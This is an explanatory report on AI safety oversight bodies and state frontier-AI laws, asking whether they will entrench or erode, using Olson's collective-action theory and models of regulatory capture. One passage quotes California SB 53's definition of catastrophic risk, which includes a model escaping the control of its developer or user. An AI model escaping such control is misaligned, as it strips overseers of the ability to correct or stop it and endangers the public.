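# Will AI Safety Institutions Harden into Entrenched Coalitions?

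## The institutions that oversee AI and what entrenchment would look like

AI safety institutions are the public bodies, private organisations and legal rules that governments and companies use to try to find and limit the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence. Most deal with frontier developers, which are companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind that train the most capable general-purpose models. Hardly any of these institutions existed before 2023. As of December 2026, they include government testing institutes, an office of the European Commission, laws in three American states, chip export controls and a small industry of private evaluators.

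People disagree about how these arrangements will age. The economist Mancur Olson argued that stable societies slowly fill with organised groups that fight over the division of income, and some scholars of regulation have described agencies that kept protecting their clients after the original problem had gone. If AI follows that pattern, the offices, fees and audits that governments are now creating will gain defenders with their own reasons to keep them. A nearer danger is that governments will strip oversight of its powers before it has had time to work.

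### Testing institutes, regulators and controls

Britain founded its AI Safety Institute in November 2023, around the time of its AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Its staff test leading models, often before release, for dangers such as help with weapons or cyberattacks, but they have no power to stop a release. The United States set up its own AI Safety Institute, also in November 2023, inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. According to NIST, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established it as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026) reports that President Trump ordered federal agencies in September 2026 to replace "artificial intelligence" with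 "Super Intelligence", which led the center to change its name again. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, which uses the new name, describes the center as industry's main point of contact in government for testing. Most of the literature predates this change and uses CAISI.

The European Union went further and passed a binding law, the AI Act, in 2024. The EU AI Office, which the European Commission opened early that year, supervises the Act's rules for general-purpose models. Those rules began to apply in August 2025. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine AI governance frameworks by the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that the EU regime covers more models, more kinds of risk and a wider set of harms than any American state law.

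Both the European and the American rules rely on compute thresholds, which are amounts of training computation, counted in operations, above which legal duties apply to a model. The American figure, 10^26 operations, comes from President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023. Trump revoked that order in January 2025, but the figure stayed in use because state legislators had borrowed it. The EU threshold is lower. Chip controls, the oldest item in the inventory, apply before a model is trained. The Commerce Department has required licences for the sale of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022.

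Federal review of models before release is newer and looser. An executive order of June 2026 created a voluntary framework for developers to give the government early access, and CAISI has testing agreements with five developers. Private evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research, which both took their present form in 2023, also test models, usually by agreement with the developer. In September 2026 the heads of the largest companies signed a Joint Commitment to work with external auditors. TechSpot notes that the companies can apparently choose their own evaluators and keep the findings private.

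### The three state laws

California acted first. Governor Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in September 2024 and signed SB 53 a year later. The law firm ZwillGen lists what SB 53 left out: safety procedures before training, annual outside audits, a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, the ability to shut a model down fully, and penalties scaled to computing cost. Other states have since adopted two of these provisions. The law-firm alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Hochul signed in its final form in March 2026, includes the 72-hour deadline. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) reports that Illinois became the first state to require an annual independent audit when Governor Pritzker signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026. SB 315 also includes the 72-hour deadline.

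Otherwise the laws share a template. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the enacted Californian text, which defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning. A "large" frontier developer is one that, with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must do so by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping the control of its developer or user.

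Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report with each new model and report critical safety incidents, and must not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk. Large developers must also write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. They must review it every year and publicly justify any material change within 30 days. They also send the state regular summaries of the risks from using their models internally, when the public cannot see the models.

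The three measures differ mostly in their timing and mechanisms. The table draws on the Californian text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, and the engrossed bill of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The Californian penalty comes from the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
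|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | Filing from January 2027, framework and audit from January 2028 |
| Who receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
| Deadline for incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Filing required to operate | No | Yes, renewed every two years | Yes, renewed every year |
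| Annual outside audit | No | No | Yes |
| Maximum penalty per violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Scheduled review | Yearly advice on definitions from 2027 | Yearly report with any recommended updates from 2028 | Yearly report with any recommended updates from 2029 |

Under all three laws, the company writes its own framework and the state can penalise it for breaking what it wrote, but no law sets a level of safety. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends mandatory transparency as the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can follow. A document that its author revises every year is also less likely to become outdated than a fixed standard. But letting companies write their own frameworks also means that the laws require little that the biggest companies were not already doing. According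 to the New York text, the major developers had voluntarily made such frameworks an industry practice, and CSIS finds that the bills that mirrored industry practice passed while the most burdensome ones failed.

New York and Illinois come closer to a licensing regime, in which an activity is forbidden until an authority permits it. In both states, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model without a current disclosure statement on file. But this is registration rather than licensing, because the statement covers names, addresses, owners and contacts, and the filing provisions don't require an official to judge whether the model is safe. Still, with the register, renewals and fees already in place, a later legislature could more easily introduce licensing.

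In both states, large developers pay the scheme's running costs through fees, in proportionate shares. The fees shield the office from a hostile budget committee, but they also make it dependent on the continued presence of a few very large companies. Those companies can then argue that they should have a say in how the office spends their money.

### Signs of entrenchment

An institution or rule is entrenched, or hardened, when it survives mainly because those who gain from it can block change, whether or not it still serves its purpose. Motives are hard to observe, but four signs of entrenchment are easier to see: the rule outlives its stated reason, it becomes harder to change, its beneficiaries organise to defend it, and it keeps newcomers out.

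SB 53 states its purpose, so observers can check whether its rules still serve it. Its findings describe the aim as tracking the frontier of AI research and warning the public of serious risks "while avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". The law uses a threshold of 10^26 operations as a proxy for that frontier. The threshold will no longer serve its purpose if dangerous models come to need less computation than that, or if ordinary firms start to exceed it. From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must advise the legislature every year on whether the definitions still fit, and observers can compare that advice with what the legislature does. One ignored recommendation would mean little, but several in a row, with an identifiable group lobbying against each, would be good evidence of entrenchment.

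How hard a rule is to change is separate from how much it costs to comply with, and depends on how many other things rely on the rule. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* describes the definitions in the three laws as nearly identical, and the same threshold appears in the Great American AI Act, a bipartisan discussion draft in Congress from June 2026. A state that now changed its threshold alone would break a uniformity that companies value. This obstacle is still small, and it would disappear if the states changed their thresholds together, but it will grow with each new statute, contract and audit manual that repeats the number.

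Once a rule produces rent, the people to watch are those who receive it. Rent is income that someone receives because the rule limits competition, beyond what they would need to stay in business. An audit firm earns an ordinary fee when many firms can compete for the work. If the law admits only a few firms and the fee rises as a result, the excess is rent, and the firms have a reason to defend the rule. Support for a rule does not prove that anyone is collecting rent. OpenAI has endorsed the state template as the basis of a de facto national standard, but a company might want that simply because following one set of rules costs less than following fifty. Lobbying that continues after the reason for the rule has lapsed would be stronger evidence.

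The state laws currently tend to favour newcomers, because the $500 million threshold spares smaller developers most of the duties and places the burden on incumbents. The federal draft could more easily close a market, since it would require large developers to hire an independent verification organization, a private body licensed by the government to check compliance and risk controls. The number of bodies that obtained a licence, and how long new applicants waited for one, would be a simple measure of whether that market stayed open to newcomers.

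Some of these signs are stronger evidence of entrenchment than others. A rule can be hard to change, fiercely defended and awkward for newcomers while still serving its purpose. Outsiders then cannot easily tell whether it survives on its merits or because of its defenders. They can distinguish the two explanations only when the reason for the rule lapses and the rule stays.

This also separates entrenchment from conditions that resemble it. Durability means only that something lasts. American airliners have had to carry flight recorders since the late 1950s, and the rule persists because investigators still need the recordings. Strictness is how much a rule demands. US regulators require the makers of large airliners to show that a full cabin can empty in 90 seconds with half the exits out of use, but they could relax that rule if the evidence changed. Regulatory capture is the steering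 of a regulator or rule away from the public interest and towards that of a regulated or otherwise organised group, and it can occur without entrenchment. Staff of the US Minerals Management Service took gifts from the oil companies they dealt with, yet the Interior Secretary ordered the agency's break-up within a month of the Deepwater Horizon explosion in 2010.

### Erosion, and the devices that bear on both failures

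Erosion is the opposite failure, in which an institution loses powers, money or independence while its purpose still stands. It is easier to detect than entrenchment because budgets, staff numbers, repeals and dismissals are publicly recorded. Closing an office whose task is finished is appropriate and does not count as erosion. The veto of SB 1047 was not erosion either, since California never granted the powers in that bill. An institution's name is weak evidence either way. The American institute lost the word "safety" from its name in 2025, then signed new testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in 2026.

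State laws are most likely to erode through preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December an executive order created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The draft Great American AI Act would preempt more narrowly, blocking for three years any state law that specifically regulates the development of AI models. The Future of Privacy Forum expects this to affect the three frontier laws most. Whether that would count as erosion depends on what replaces the state laws. The draft would carry most of their duties into federal law and add a verification regime. Passing all of it would move oversight to the federal government, but passing the preemption without the duties would remove that oversight.

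The three-year limit on that provision is a sunset clause, which ends a law, rule or agency on a set date unless the legislature renews it. Periodic review, such as California's yearly look at its definitions, is a scheduled duty to re-examine a rule that stays in force unless someone changes it. Most of the time legislators do nothing, in which case a sunset clause ends good rules as well as bad ones, while a review leaves both in force. A sunset clause can therefore speed up erosion even though it guards against entrenchment.

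Contestability is the ability of outsiders to effectively challenge a regulator's decisions, evidence or position. The state laws offer rather little of it. Members of the public may report an incident, but officials need not review their reports. New York and Illinois create no private right to sue, and all three states exempt developers' incident reports from their public-records laws. There are decent security reasons for this secrecy, but it makes it hard for an outside researcher to show that an office has become too lenient or is still focused on a danger that has passed.

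These ideas are hard to test on AI itself because the institutions that oversee it are so new. Spangler's *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (2026) dates the New York office's first full-time hire to September 2026. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that by mid-November the office had opened registration for developers and the attorney general had announced a unit to enforce the law. California's statute has been in force for eleven months, and its first review of definitions is not due until January. Apart from the chip controls, almost everything in the inventory dates from 2023 or later, which is too recent for the original reasons for most of it to have lapsed. For now, the case for or against entrenchment has to rest on theory, on the history of regulators old enough to have become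 entrenched or disappeared, and on early signs such as who lobbies for a rule and who pays for the office that runs it.

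## How organised groups form and accumulate

Defending a rule takes money and effort, so a rule that has lost its purpose survives only if someone finds it worth defending. Mancur Olson gave the most influential account of who does. He explained in a 1965 book why some groups organise while others don't, and in a 1982 book what happens to a country as organised groups accumulate.

### Free riding and the advantage of small groups

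In *The Logic of Collective Action*, Olson (1965) argued that self-interested people often will not act together to promote a common interest. Economists and political scientists had previously assumed that they would. The problem arises because the group's gain is a public good, meaning that nobody can exclude a member from it. Olson's dictionary entry *collective action* (2008) gives the example of farmers who would all profit from a tariff on imports of their crop. A farmer who pays dues to a lobby gets the higher price, but so does a neighbour who pays nothing, and one farmer's dues are unlikely to decide whether the tariff passes. It is therefore rational for each farmer to free ride, which means letting others pay. If every farmer does so, the lobby never forms, even though they would all be better off with it.

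Members of a small group have more reason to lobby than members of a large one. When an industry has two identical firms, each gets half of whatever its own lobbying wins, which may be enough to justify lobbying alone. Each firm's choices also visibly affect the other's profits, so the two have a reason to bargain over who pays. A member's share of what it wins for the group shrinks as the group grows, to a tenth with ten members and a millionth with a million. In a group of a million, bargaining is pointless because no member's refusal to contribute makes any difference to the rest.

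Olson expressed the point as an inequality. Let V_g be the total value of a rule to the group, C the cost of the campaign that secures it, and F_i the fraction of the gain that goes to member i. A member who pays for the whole campaign receives F_i × V_g and spends C, so it comes out ahead when

F_i > C/V_g

Suppose a rule is worth $1 billion, split equally among five firms, and the campaign for it costs $50 million. Each firm's share of the gain (0.20) exceeds the ratio of cost to gain (0.05), so any one of them would pay for the whole campaign and still clear $150 million. The same is true for any industry with fewer than twenty equal firms. If the $1 billion were instead spread over 100 million users, each would have only $10 at stake, and nobody would pay for the campaign. Few would even send a dollar to a joint fund, since one dollar in 50 million would not change the result.

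The inequality assumes that the campaign is sure to work. If it has a one-in-four chance, a firm's expected gain drops from $200 million to $50 million, which only equals the cost, so the firms would have to pool their money. Even when one firm could profitably pay alone, each would rather gain $200 million while another firm pays than $150 million after paying itself. Heckelman (2007), in *Explaining the Rain*, compares a similar situation to the game of chicken, in which each player waits for the other to give way. The player who gives way does worse than the other but still better than if neither had.

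When stakes are unequal, the member with the most to gain often ends up paying. Suppose the campaign costs $150 million, and one firm would collect 60% of the billion while four others would collect 10% each. Only the big firm would gain enough to pay for the campaign alone, and the four small ones would ride free. Olson called this the "exploitation of the great by the small" and saw it in military alliances and cartels. The big firm also spends less than would be best for the group. It keeps 60 cents of each dollar the group gains, so it stops when another dollar of lobbying would bring the group less than about $1.67, although the group would profit from anything above $1.

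Large groups can organise if they have what Olson called selective incentives, which are rewards or penalties that depend on whether a member has contributed. Labour unions made membership a condition of employment. American farm organisations deducted their dues from the rebates that farm cooperatives paid to members, and medical and legal associations offered certification, referrals and insurance. Established groups find selective incentives more easily than outsiders. The unemployed have no workplace to picket, and Olson noted that those who would profit from entering a closed industry or profession almost never have selective incentives. The firms that a licensing regime keeps out are therefore among the least able to organise against it.

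American car dealers illustrate the imbalance. Law & Liberty's *Interest Groups and the Rise, or Decline, of the American Nation* describes their partly successful campaign to get state legislatures to stop Tesla from selling directly to buyers. In the states polled, more than 80% of respondents thought Tesla should be allowed to. But a dealer will vote on that issue alone, while most car buyers vote on other issues.

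### Why stable societies gather coalitions

*The Rise and Decline of Nations* (1982) extends the argument to how organised groups accumulate over time. Even small groups need able leaders, favourable circumstances and a long period of bargaining before they can act together. Revolution, dictatorship or defeat in war can destroy groups that have organised. A society that stays stable therefore has more of these groups with each decade.

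Most of the groups that accumulate will be distributional coalitions, which seek to redistribute income. Heckelman explains why with the logic of the earlier book. Faster growth benefits nearly everyone, so a group that campaigns for it bears the whole cost of the campaign but receives only a small share of the gain. If the group campaigns for a tariff on its own product instead, it keeps much of the gain while other people bear the cost of the tariff. Groups that succeed are also imitated. Econlib's biography of Olson gives the example of steelmakers winning limits on imports, which prompts other industries to form lobbies to restrict imports that compete with their own products, such as tyres.

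Olson drew nine implications from this, four of which appear in Marginal Revolution's *The Rise and Decline and Rise Again of Mancur Olson*. One is the accumulation itself. A coalition also decides more slowly than the firms in it, because its members must agree among themselves and then bargain with other coalitions. Members with a stake in existing methods resist new technology and delay the movement of workers and capital to better uses. Regulation also becomes more complicated as coalitions multiply. Greenspun (2009), in *How rich countries die*, quotes Olson on factories with many trade unions, each holding a monopoly over a different craft. A manager who wanted to reorganise production there might have needed every union's consent.

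For AI oversight, this slowness probably matters more than the loss of national income. If a regulator has to clear each revision of its rules with developers, auditors and other agencies, it can fall behind the technology even if everyone acts in good faith.

Olson made an exception for "encompassing" organisations, whose members make up a large part of society. A group that receives 1% of national income and bears 1% of any national loss gains from a transfer to itself until the loss to society reaches 100 times the size of the transfer. For a group with a third of national income, the limit is three times. The larger group would also receive a third of the benefit of any policy that raised growth, which gives it some reason to campaign for one. A union federation that covers most of a country's workers thus has more reason than a craft union to care whether employers prosper. Knack (2002),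 in *Social capital, growth and poverty*, uses American sugar producers as an example of a narrow group. They will lobby for import quotas that raise their profits at consumers' expense, even though they have no wish to hurt consumers.

Heckelman points out that, in Olson's theory, constant instability opens new avenues for rent-seeking, so the best prospects for growth follow a recent upheaval that gives way to lasting stability. Frequently rewriting AI laws could have a similar drawback, since each rewrite gives lobbyists another chance to influence them. Rather than upheaval, Olson proposed better public understanding of economics as a remedy. According to *Dr Olson's Antidote For Institutional Sclerosis* (Considine and Butler, 2010), he at first admitted that he did not know how, or whether, this would work, and returned to the problem in a 1989 paper.

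### Tests on countries and American states

Olson's best-known evidence compares countries after the Second World War. Germany, Japan and Italy all grew very quickly after dictatorship and defeat, which he thought had destroyed their coalitions. Britain had kept its institutions and interest groups. It had led the world in growth for nearly a century, but by the postwar decades its slow growth was known as the "British disease". The pattern fits the theory, though it rests on a handful of countries. The defeated countries also had ruined factories to rebuild and American technology to copy, and either could have produced fast growth even if their coalitions had survived.

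Olson also tested his theory on the American states, which gave him more cases and a common legal system. He measured a state's age from the date it joined the Union, or from the end of the Civil War for the former Confederate states, because their institutions were rebuilt after it. Heckelman reports that, as Olson predicted, older states had higher union membership, states with higher membership had slower income growth, and older states grew more slowly. But union membership is only a rough proxy for organised interests, and it reveals little about the small groups of firms that Olson considered most likely to organise in his 1965 book. According to Oates and Wallis (1988) in *Does Economic Sclerosis Set in With Age?*, the data came from the 1960s, so the test could not show whether a given state slowed down as it aged.

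The economist Peter Murrell tested the mechanism more directly by comparing new and old industries in Britain and West Germany. He reasoned that special interests take time to form and so should affect new industries less. Greenspun reports that the gap in growth between new and old industries was significantly larger in Britain. This is harder to explain by national character or postwar rebuilding, which should affect both kinds of industry. It is also the most relevant result for AI, because it suggests that a young field can escape the sclerosis of the country around it, at least for a while.

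Heckelman reviewed more than 50 works published in the 25 years after Olson's book, including regressions and detailed histories of single countries. He judged the theory "generally but certainly not universally supported", and found that the studies' conclusions did not vary systematically with their method, type of publication or authors' location. This is fairly encouraging for Olson, but only a few of the studies directly tested whether stable societies accumulate groups. The others either tested whether groups reduce efficiency and growth, or related stability to growth and paid little attention to the groups themselves. Growth can slow for many reasons, so neither kind of study provides much evidence about entrenchment.

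Direct measures of group membership provide less support for the theory. Knack and Keefer (1997), in *Does Social Capital Have an Economic Payoff?*, compared 29 market economies using the World Values Surveys, which ask people in many countries about their beliefs and memberships. They found no association between membership in formal groups and economic performance. If groups generally slowed growth, one would expect a negative relationship. But these surveys count members of churches and cultural societies along with union members, and they would miss a cartel of five firms. The result is therefore stronger evidence against the claim that joining groups is generally harmful than against Olson's claim about narrow lobbies.

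Newer work has not settled the matter. Cole (2014), in *Short- and long-term growth effects of special interest groups in the U.S*, calls the earlier results "mixed and inconclusive" and suggests that this may be partly because researchers ignored differences between short-run and long-run effects. Hager (2020), in *Special Interest Groups and Growth*, used a meta-regression, which uses the features of many studies to explain why their results differ. Hager concludes that the theory is too broad and complex for econometric methods to cover, and that a proper test must also examine the institutions in which groups operate. This advice is reasonable, but it also means that Olson's thesis is not well enough established to be a basis for forecasting the future of an AI regulator.

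### Objections and replies

The strongest evidence against the steady increase in groups that Olson described comes from historical counts. Unger and van Waarden (1999), in *Interest associations and economic growth*, show that numbers rise at first and then level off or fall, as fewer groups form and more of them merge. Britain had 24.7% as many trade unions in 1985 as at the peak in 1920. The figure was 37.4% for Sweden and 68.4% for the Netherlands, measured from peaks in the early 1930s. The number of American trade associations appears to level off at about 1,400.

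A defender of Olson can reply that the number of groups is a poor measure of their power. The average British union grew from 1,341 members in the 1890s to 26,887 in the early 1980s, and union officials sought mergers partly to gain influence and bargaining power. Larger unions may also be more encompassing, in which case Olson would expect them to behave better. This reply has some force, but it makes the theory hard to test by counting groups. If more groups mean sclerosis, and fewer groups mean either more power or more restraint, almost any count fits the theory. For a useful test, researchers have to specify in advance which groups are narrow and what they would block.

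Unger and van Waarden also dispute the effect of war. In a study of business associations in nine countries, the West German associations were on average 67 years old in 1985, and the British ones 58. Wartime governments encouraged firms to form associations in order to organise production, and the associations that the Nazis dissolved in the Netherlands often reappeared after 1945. This evidence weakens Olson's account of Germany, but less than the averages suggest, because the ages include those of direct predecessors. An association that a dictatorship had abolished and its members later refounded could still count as old, even if it had lost its influence.

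Groups may also offset one another. Steelmakers want a tariff on steel, but carmakers have to buy the steel and are few enough to organise against it. Virginia Gray and David Lowery retested Olson's model on the American states in 1988 with a more thorough measure of interest groups, and found influences quite different from those he had predicted. Paul Brace, Youssef Cohen and colleagues objected in *How much do interest groups influence state economic growth?* that Gray and Lowery had misspecified the causes of growth. Offsetting works only when both sides are organised, so it protects carmakers from steelmakers much better than it protects car buyers, who are harder to organise.

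The political scientist Robert Putnam was more optimistic about groups, arguing that people who cooperate in associations learn to trust others, including strangers. Knack places Olson and Putnam, with some exaggeration, at opposite ends of a continuum and treats the balance between them as an empirical question. Knack and Keefer found no association between membership and trust in the 29 economies, so that evidence does not favour Putnam either. They did find more trust in countries whose institutions restrain predatory rulers. Knack adds that groups have less to gain from fighting over income where property rights and the rule of law are secure, because politics determines less of who gets it. The same group could therefore do more harm under a regulator with wide discretion than under one with narrow, settled powers.

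Older states and countries may also grow more slowly because they are richer, even if interest groups have no effect. They have often been wealthier than younger ones, and poorer economies can grow faster by adopting methods that already exist elsewhere. Researchers can control for initial income, and Murrell's comparison of industries within each country avoids part of the problem. But a simple correlation between age and growth, like the one in Olson's state data, cannot separate the two explanations.

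Powerful groups sometimes support change. *Lobbying for Industrialization* uses more than 150 years of petitions in the United States and Britain to measure who lobbied as these countries industrialised. Manufacturers and merchants lobbied most actively for industrialisation. Industrial concentration increased this lobbying, while concentrated landownership slowed it. A small, well-organised group will push for change if it expects to profit from it. This evidence is more consistent with Olson's account of who organises than with his generalisation that coalitions slow adaptation.

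### What this implies for a young regulatory field

According to Olson's theory, a new field such as AI oversight should be at its most flexible now. Few groups depend on the rules for their income, and those that eventually will have not yet worked out how to act together. The firms with the largest stakes should organise first, and users last, if at all. Because frontier developers are so few, they need much less time to organise than farmers or factory workers did. The slow pace of organising that Olson describes in his second book may apply mainly to groups that the rules create, such as auditors.

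Older groups can also move into a new field. An April 2026 essay at Econlib applies Olson's theory to German tax consultants, whose income depends on the complexity of the tax code. It argues that if AI could prepare returns cheaply, consultants would be likely to lobby for a law making such returns invalid until a certified professional had reviewed them, and would cite privacy or liability as the reason. This is conjecture, and some human review may be worth its cost. But a young field does not necessarily start free of organised interests, because established professions bring their associations and selective incentives with them.

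A rule can come to serve a lobby even if it was not adopted as a favour to one. *Policy Persistence and Rent Extraction* (2013) models politicians who back a lobby's project because it brings clear economic benefits, and who may go on backing it after those benefits have run out, when their support yields only private rents. If AI rules follow this path, a regulator that performs well in 2027 could still be entrenched in 2040.

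The theory is much less definite about whether organised groups will entrench a safety rule or erode it. A rule might cost five firms $1 billion between them and spare 100 million people an expected harm of $20 each. It would be worth keeping, because its $2 billion benefit exceeds its cost. But if repeal would save each firm $200 million, any one of them would pay for a $50 million campaign to repeal it, and no member of the public would pay to stop the campaign. Olson's logic therefore predicts erosion here, and it predicts entrenchment when a small group profits from a rule. Disclosure duties that burden a few large developers look vulnerable to erosion. Mandatory audits could go either way, since they burden developers but give auditors a reason to defend them.

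Olson also doesn't say how long groups take to accumulate. Nearly all the American states he compared had existed for about half a century or more, whereas most AI oversight bodies have existed for three years or less. His inequality measures a member's stake by what the member values, which may not be money. A wealthy donor who cares intensely about preventing a catastrophe may pay for a campaign that benefits millions of free riders, so some diffuse interests will still have a defender. Olson largely leaves out the officials who run the oversight bodies, although they decide how far a lobby gets and have their own budgets and careers to protect.

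## How regulators age: capture, rigidity and abolition

Unlike Olson, other scholars have studied the regulators themselves. Their best-known claim is that an agency begins by policing an industry and ends up protecting it. The American record partly supports this, but Congress also abolished two regulators that had looked thoroughly entrenched, the Civil Aeronautics Board and the Interstate Commerce Commission.

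### Bernstein's life cycle

The political scientist Marver Bernstein gave the classic account of how regulators age in *Regulating Business by Independent Commission* (1955), a study of American regulatory commissions. He divided an agency's life into four phases. During gestation, which can last twenty years or more, a grievance builds until a crisis pushes the legislature to pass a law, usually a vague compromise. In its youth the agency is crusading but inexperienced, and the firms it regulates have better lawyers. The reformers who campaigned for the law think they have won and move on to other causes. By maturity the agency has lost its political support and learns to get along with the industry. It relies on precedent, avoids fights and falls behind on its cases. In old age it mainly tries to keep things as they are, until a scandal or emergency starts the cycle again.

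The reformers' departure drives this decline more than age does, so an agency whose public supporters stay interested might not decline this way.

In Weingast's (1978) "political cycles" model, producers dominate an agency once voters stop rewarding politicians for acting on the issue, and a captured agency can revive if voters start to care again. Bernstein also expected a scandal to revive an agency, but in Weingast's model both decline and recovery depend on elections, and an agency doesn't have to pass through fixed stages.

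### Regulation in exchange for political support

In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), the University of Chicago economist George Stigler argued that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and operates mainly for its benefit. He rejected the idea that regulators start out well and decline. On his view, criticising the Interstate Commerce Commission for favouring railroads makes as much sense as criticising a grocery chain for selling groceries.

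An industry can ask the state for subsidies, limits on new competitors, restrictions on substitute products, or help in fixing prices. Stigler expected every industry with enough political power to seek control over entry, because new firms would otherwise enter and share the gains. His example was American quotas on oil imports, which cost consumers about $5 billion a year. Refiners would have been just as happy with $2.5 billion in cash, except that they would have had to split it with every new refinery.

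In return for these favours, the industry provides votes and resources, such as campaign contributions and fund-raising. Voters rarely stop this exchange because they choose representatives only every few years, and each choice covers hundreds of policies.

Stigler's evidence was thin. He found that in the early 1930s, states allowed heavier trucks where farmers owned more trucks, where railroads specialised in long hauls that trucks couldn't match, and where the roads were better. This fits his theory, but a state that cared only about its roads would also allow heavier trucks on better ones. In his tests on occupational licensing, more than half the coefficients were not statistically significant. ProMarket notes that Stigler claimed only a "modicum" of support.

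His Chicago colleague Sam Peltzman extended the theory in 1976 by giving consumers some influence. In Peltzman's model, a regulator wants as much political support as possible. Support M rises with the industry's profit π and falls as the price p rises. Profit itself depends on the price, as π = f(p). The regulator therefore raises the price until the support it would lose from consumers equals the support it would gain from the industry:

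−M_p / M_π = f′(p)

Here M_p is the change in support from a small rise in price, M_π is the change in support from a small rise in profit, and f′(p) is the extra profit from a small rise in price.

Suppose a product costs $20 to make, and buyers take 100,000 units minus 1,000 for every dollar of the price. A monopolist would charge $60, sell 40,000 units and earn $1.6 million. Cutting that price to $59 would reduce profit by only $1,000, so a regulator could please consumers at almost no cost to the industry. Competition would push the price down to $20. Raising it to $21 would give the industry $79,000, so a small increase would win the regulator a lot of industry support. The regulator therefore settles on a price somewhere in between. If cutting the price by a dollar wins as much support from consumers as an extra $40,000 of profit wins from the industry, the regulator's best price is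 $40. If consumers become more attentive and that figure rises to $60,000, the best price falls to $30.

The model thus predicts partial capture, to a degree that varies with each side's political strength. It also implies that regulators favour producers more in recessions and consumers more in booms.

Peltzman later narrowed the theory's scope. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) quotes his view that capture fits trucking and occupational licensing. He found the environmental and other "social" regulation spreading at the time hard to explain as a favour to industry. Most current AI rules look more like social regulation, since they don't set prices or restrict entry. Licensing that limited the number of developers would make AI regulation more like the cases Stigler had in mind.

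### Why repeated dealing leads to collusion and rigid rules

Stigler and Peltzman describe a bargain but don't explain how the parties enforce it. A regulator can't sue a firm for failing to deliver a promised favour. *The Life Cycle of Regulatory Agencies* (Martimort, 1999) traces capture to repeated interaction between an agency and an interest group, which helps explain why capture might take time to develop.

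A legislature creates an agency to find out a firm's costs, which the firm itself knows. Sometimes the agency gets evidence that costs are low, which would justify a lower price. Reporting the evidence would reduce the firm's profit, so if the agency keeps quiet, the firm can return part of the profit it would have lost as a favour, perhaps a future job or an easier working life.

If they dealt with each other only once, the firm would keep the profit and never deliver the favour. The agency would expect this and report the evidence. But if they deal with each other year after year, a firm that breaks its promise also loses the agency's silence in later years. A simplified version shows how much this matters. Let R be the profit at stake, b the value of the favour, q the chance that the same situation arises in any later year, and δ the present value of a dollar next year, including the chance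 that the relationship will have ended by then. The firm keeps its promise if

b ≤ [δ / (1 − δ)] × q × (R − b)

The left side is what the firm saves by cheating once, and the right side is what it loses afterwards. Suppose $100 million is at stake and the situation arises in half of all years. If δ is 0.5, because the official may soon leave, the firm can credibly promise no more than about $33 million. If δ is 0.9, it can credibly promise up to about $82 million. Years of kept promises may strengthen the arrangement further by giving the firm and the agency more reason to trust each other.

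The legislature can reward the agency for reporting, but the reward has to exceed the firm's offer, and in a long relationship that becomes expensive. It can spend less by reducing the agency's discretion, so that less depends on what the agency reports. If the law holds prices within a narrow band, perhaps only $50 million will be at stake, and the largest credible favour falls by half, to about $41 million. But policy then makes less use of what the agency knows.

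An agency can become rigid even if nobody ever captures it. An old agency that mechanically applies detailed rules may look captured from outside, even though the legislature limited its discretion to prevent capture. In Martimort's model, the long-run outcome depends on how patient the legislature, the regulator and the firm are, and on what information they have. Conditions in AI oversight seem to favour collusion, since the same few developers may deal with the same offices for decades. Rotating staff would shorten these relationships, but the agency would lose some expertise.

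Independence from politicians can make a regulator more likely to be captured but its policy less likely to erode. *Regulatory Inertia* (Faure-Grimaud and Martimort, 2003) shows that an independent regulator has more room to collude with interest groups, but that a new government also finds it harder to change the regulator's policy.

### Information and careers

Officials can adopt an industry's view of a problem without taking favours from it. Firms usually have the best data on their own products, and they pay for much of the relevant research. Using this material saves an agency money, but the firms decide what to study and what to send. *Rulemaking in the Shade* (2011), by Wendy Wagner, Katherine Barnes and Lisa Peters, examines 90 federal rules on toxic air pollution. Before the Environmental Protection Agency published its proposals, industry had about 170 times as many informal contacts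 with it as public interest groups did. Much of this contact was probably necessary, because the agency needed to know how the factories worked, but officials still drafted the rules after hearing mostly from industry.

Job offers are the other common route to capture. De Chiara and Schwarz (2023), in *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture*, explain why a firm might prefer them to bribes. Bribes are secret, but hiring a lenient official is public, so the remaining officials learn that the firm rewards leniency. They still find that a blanket ban on such jobs is usually less efficient than a rule that depends on what the official reported. A ban would keep useful expertise out of the private sector, and agencies might have to pay more to recruit staff who could no longer expect a lucrative job later.

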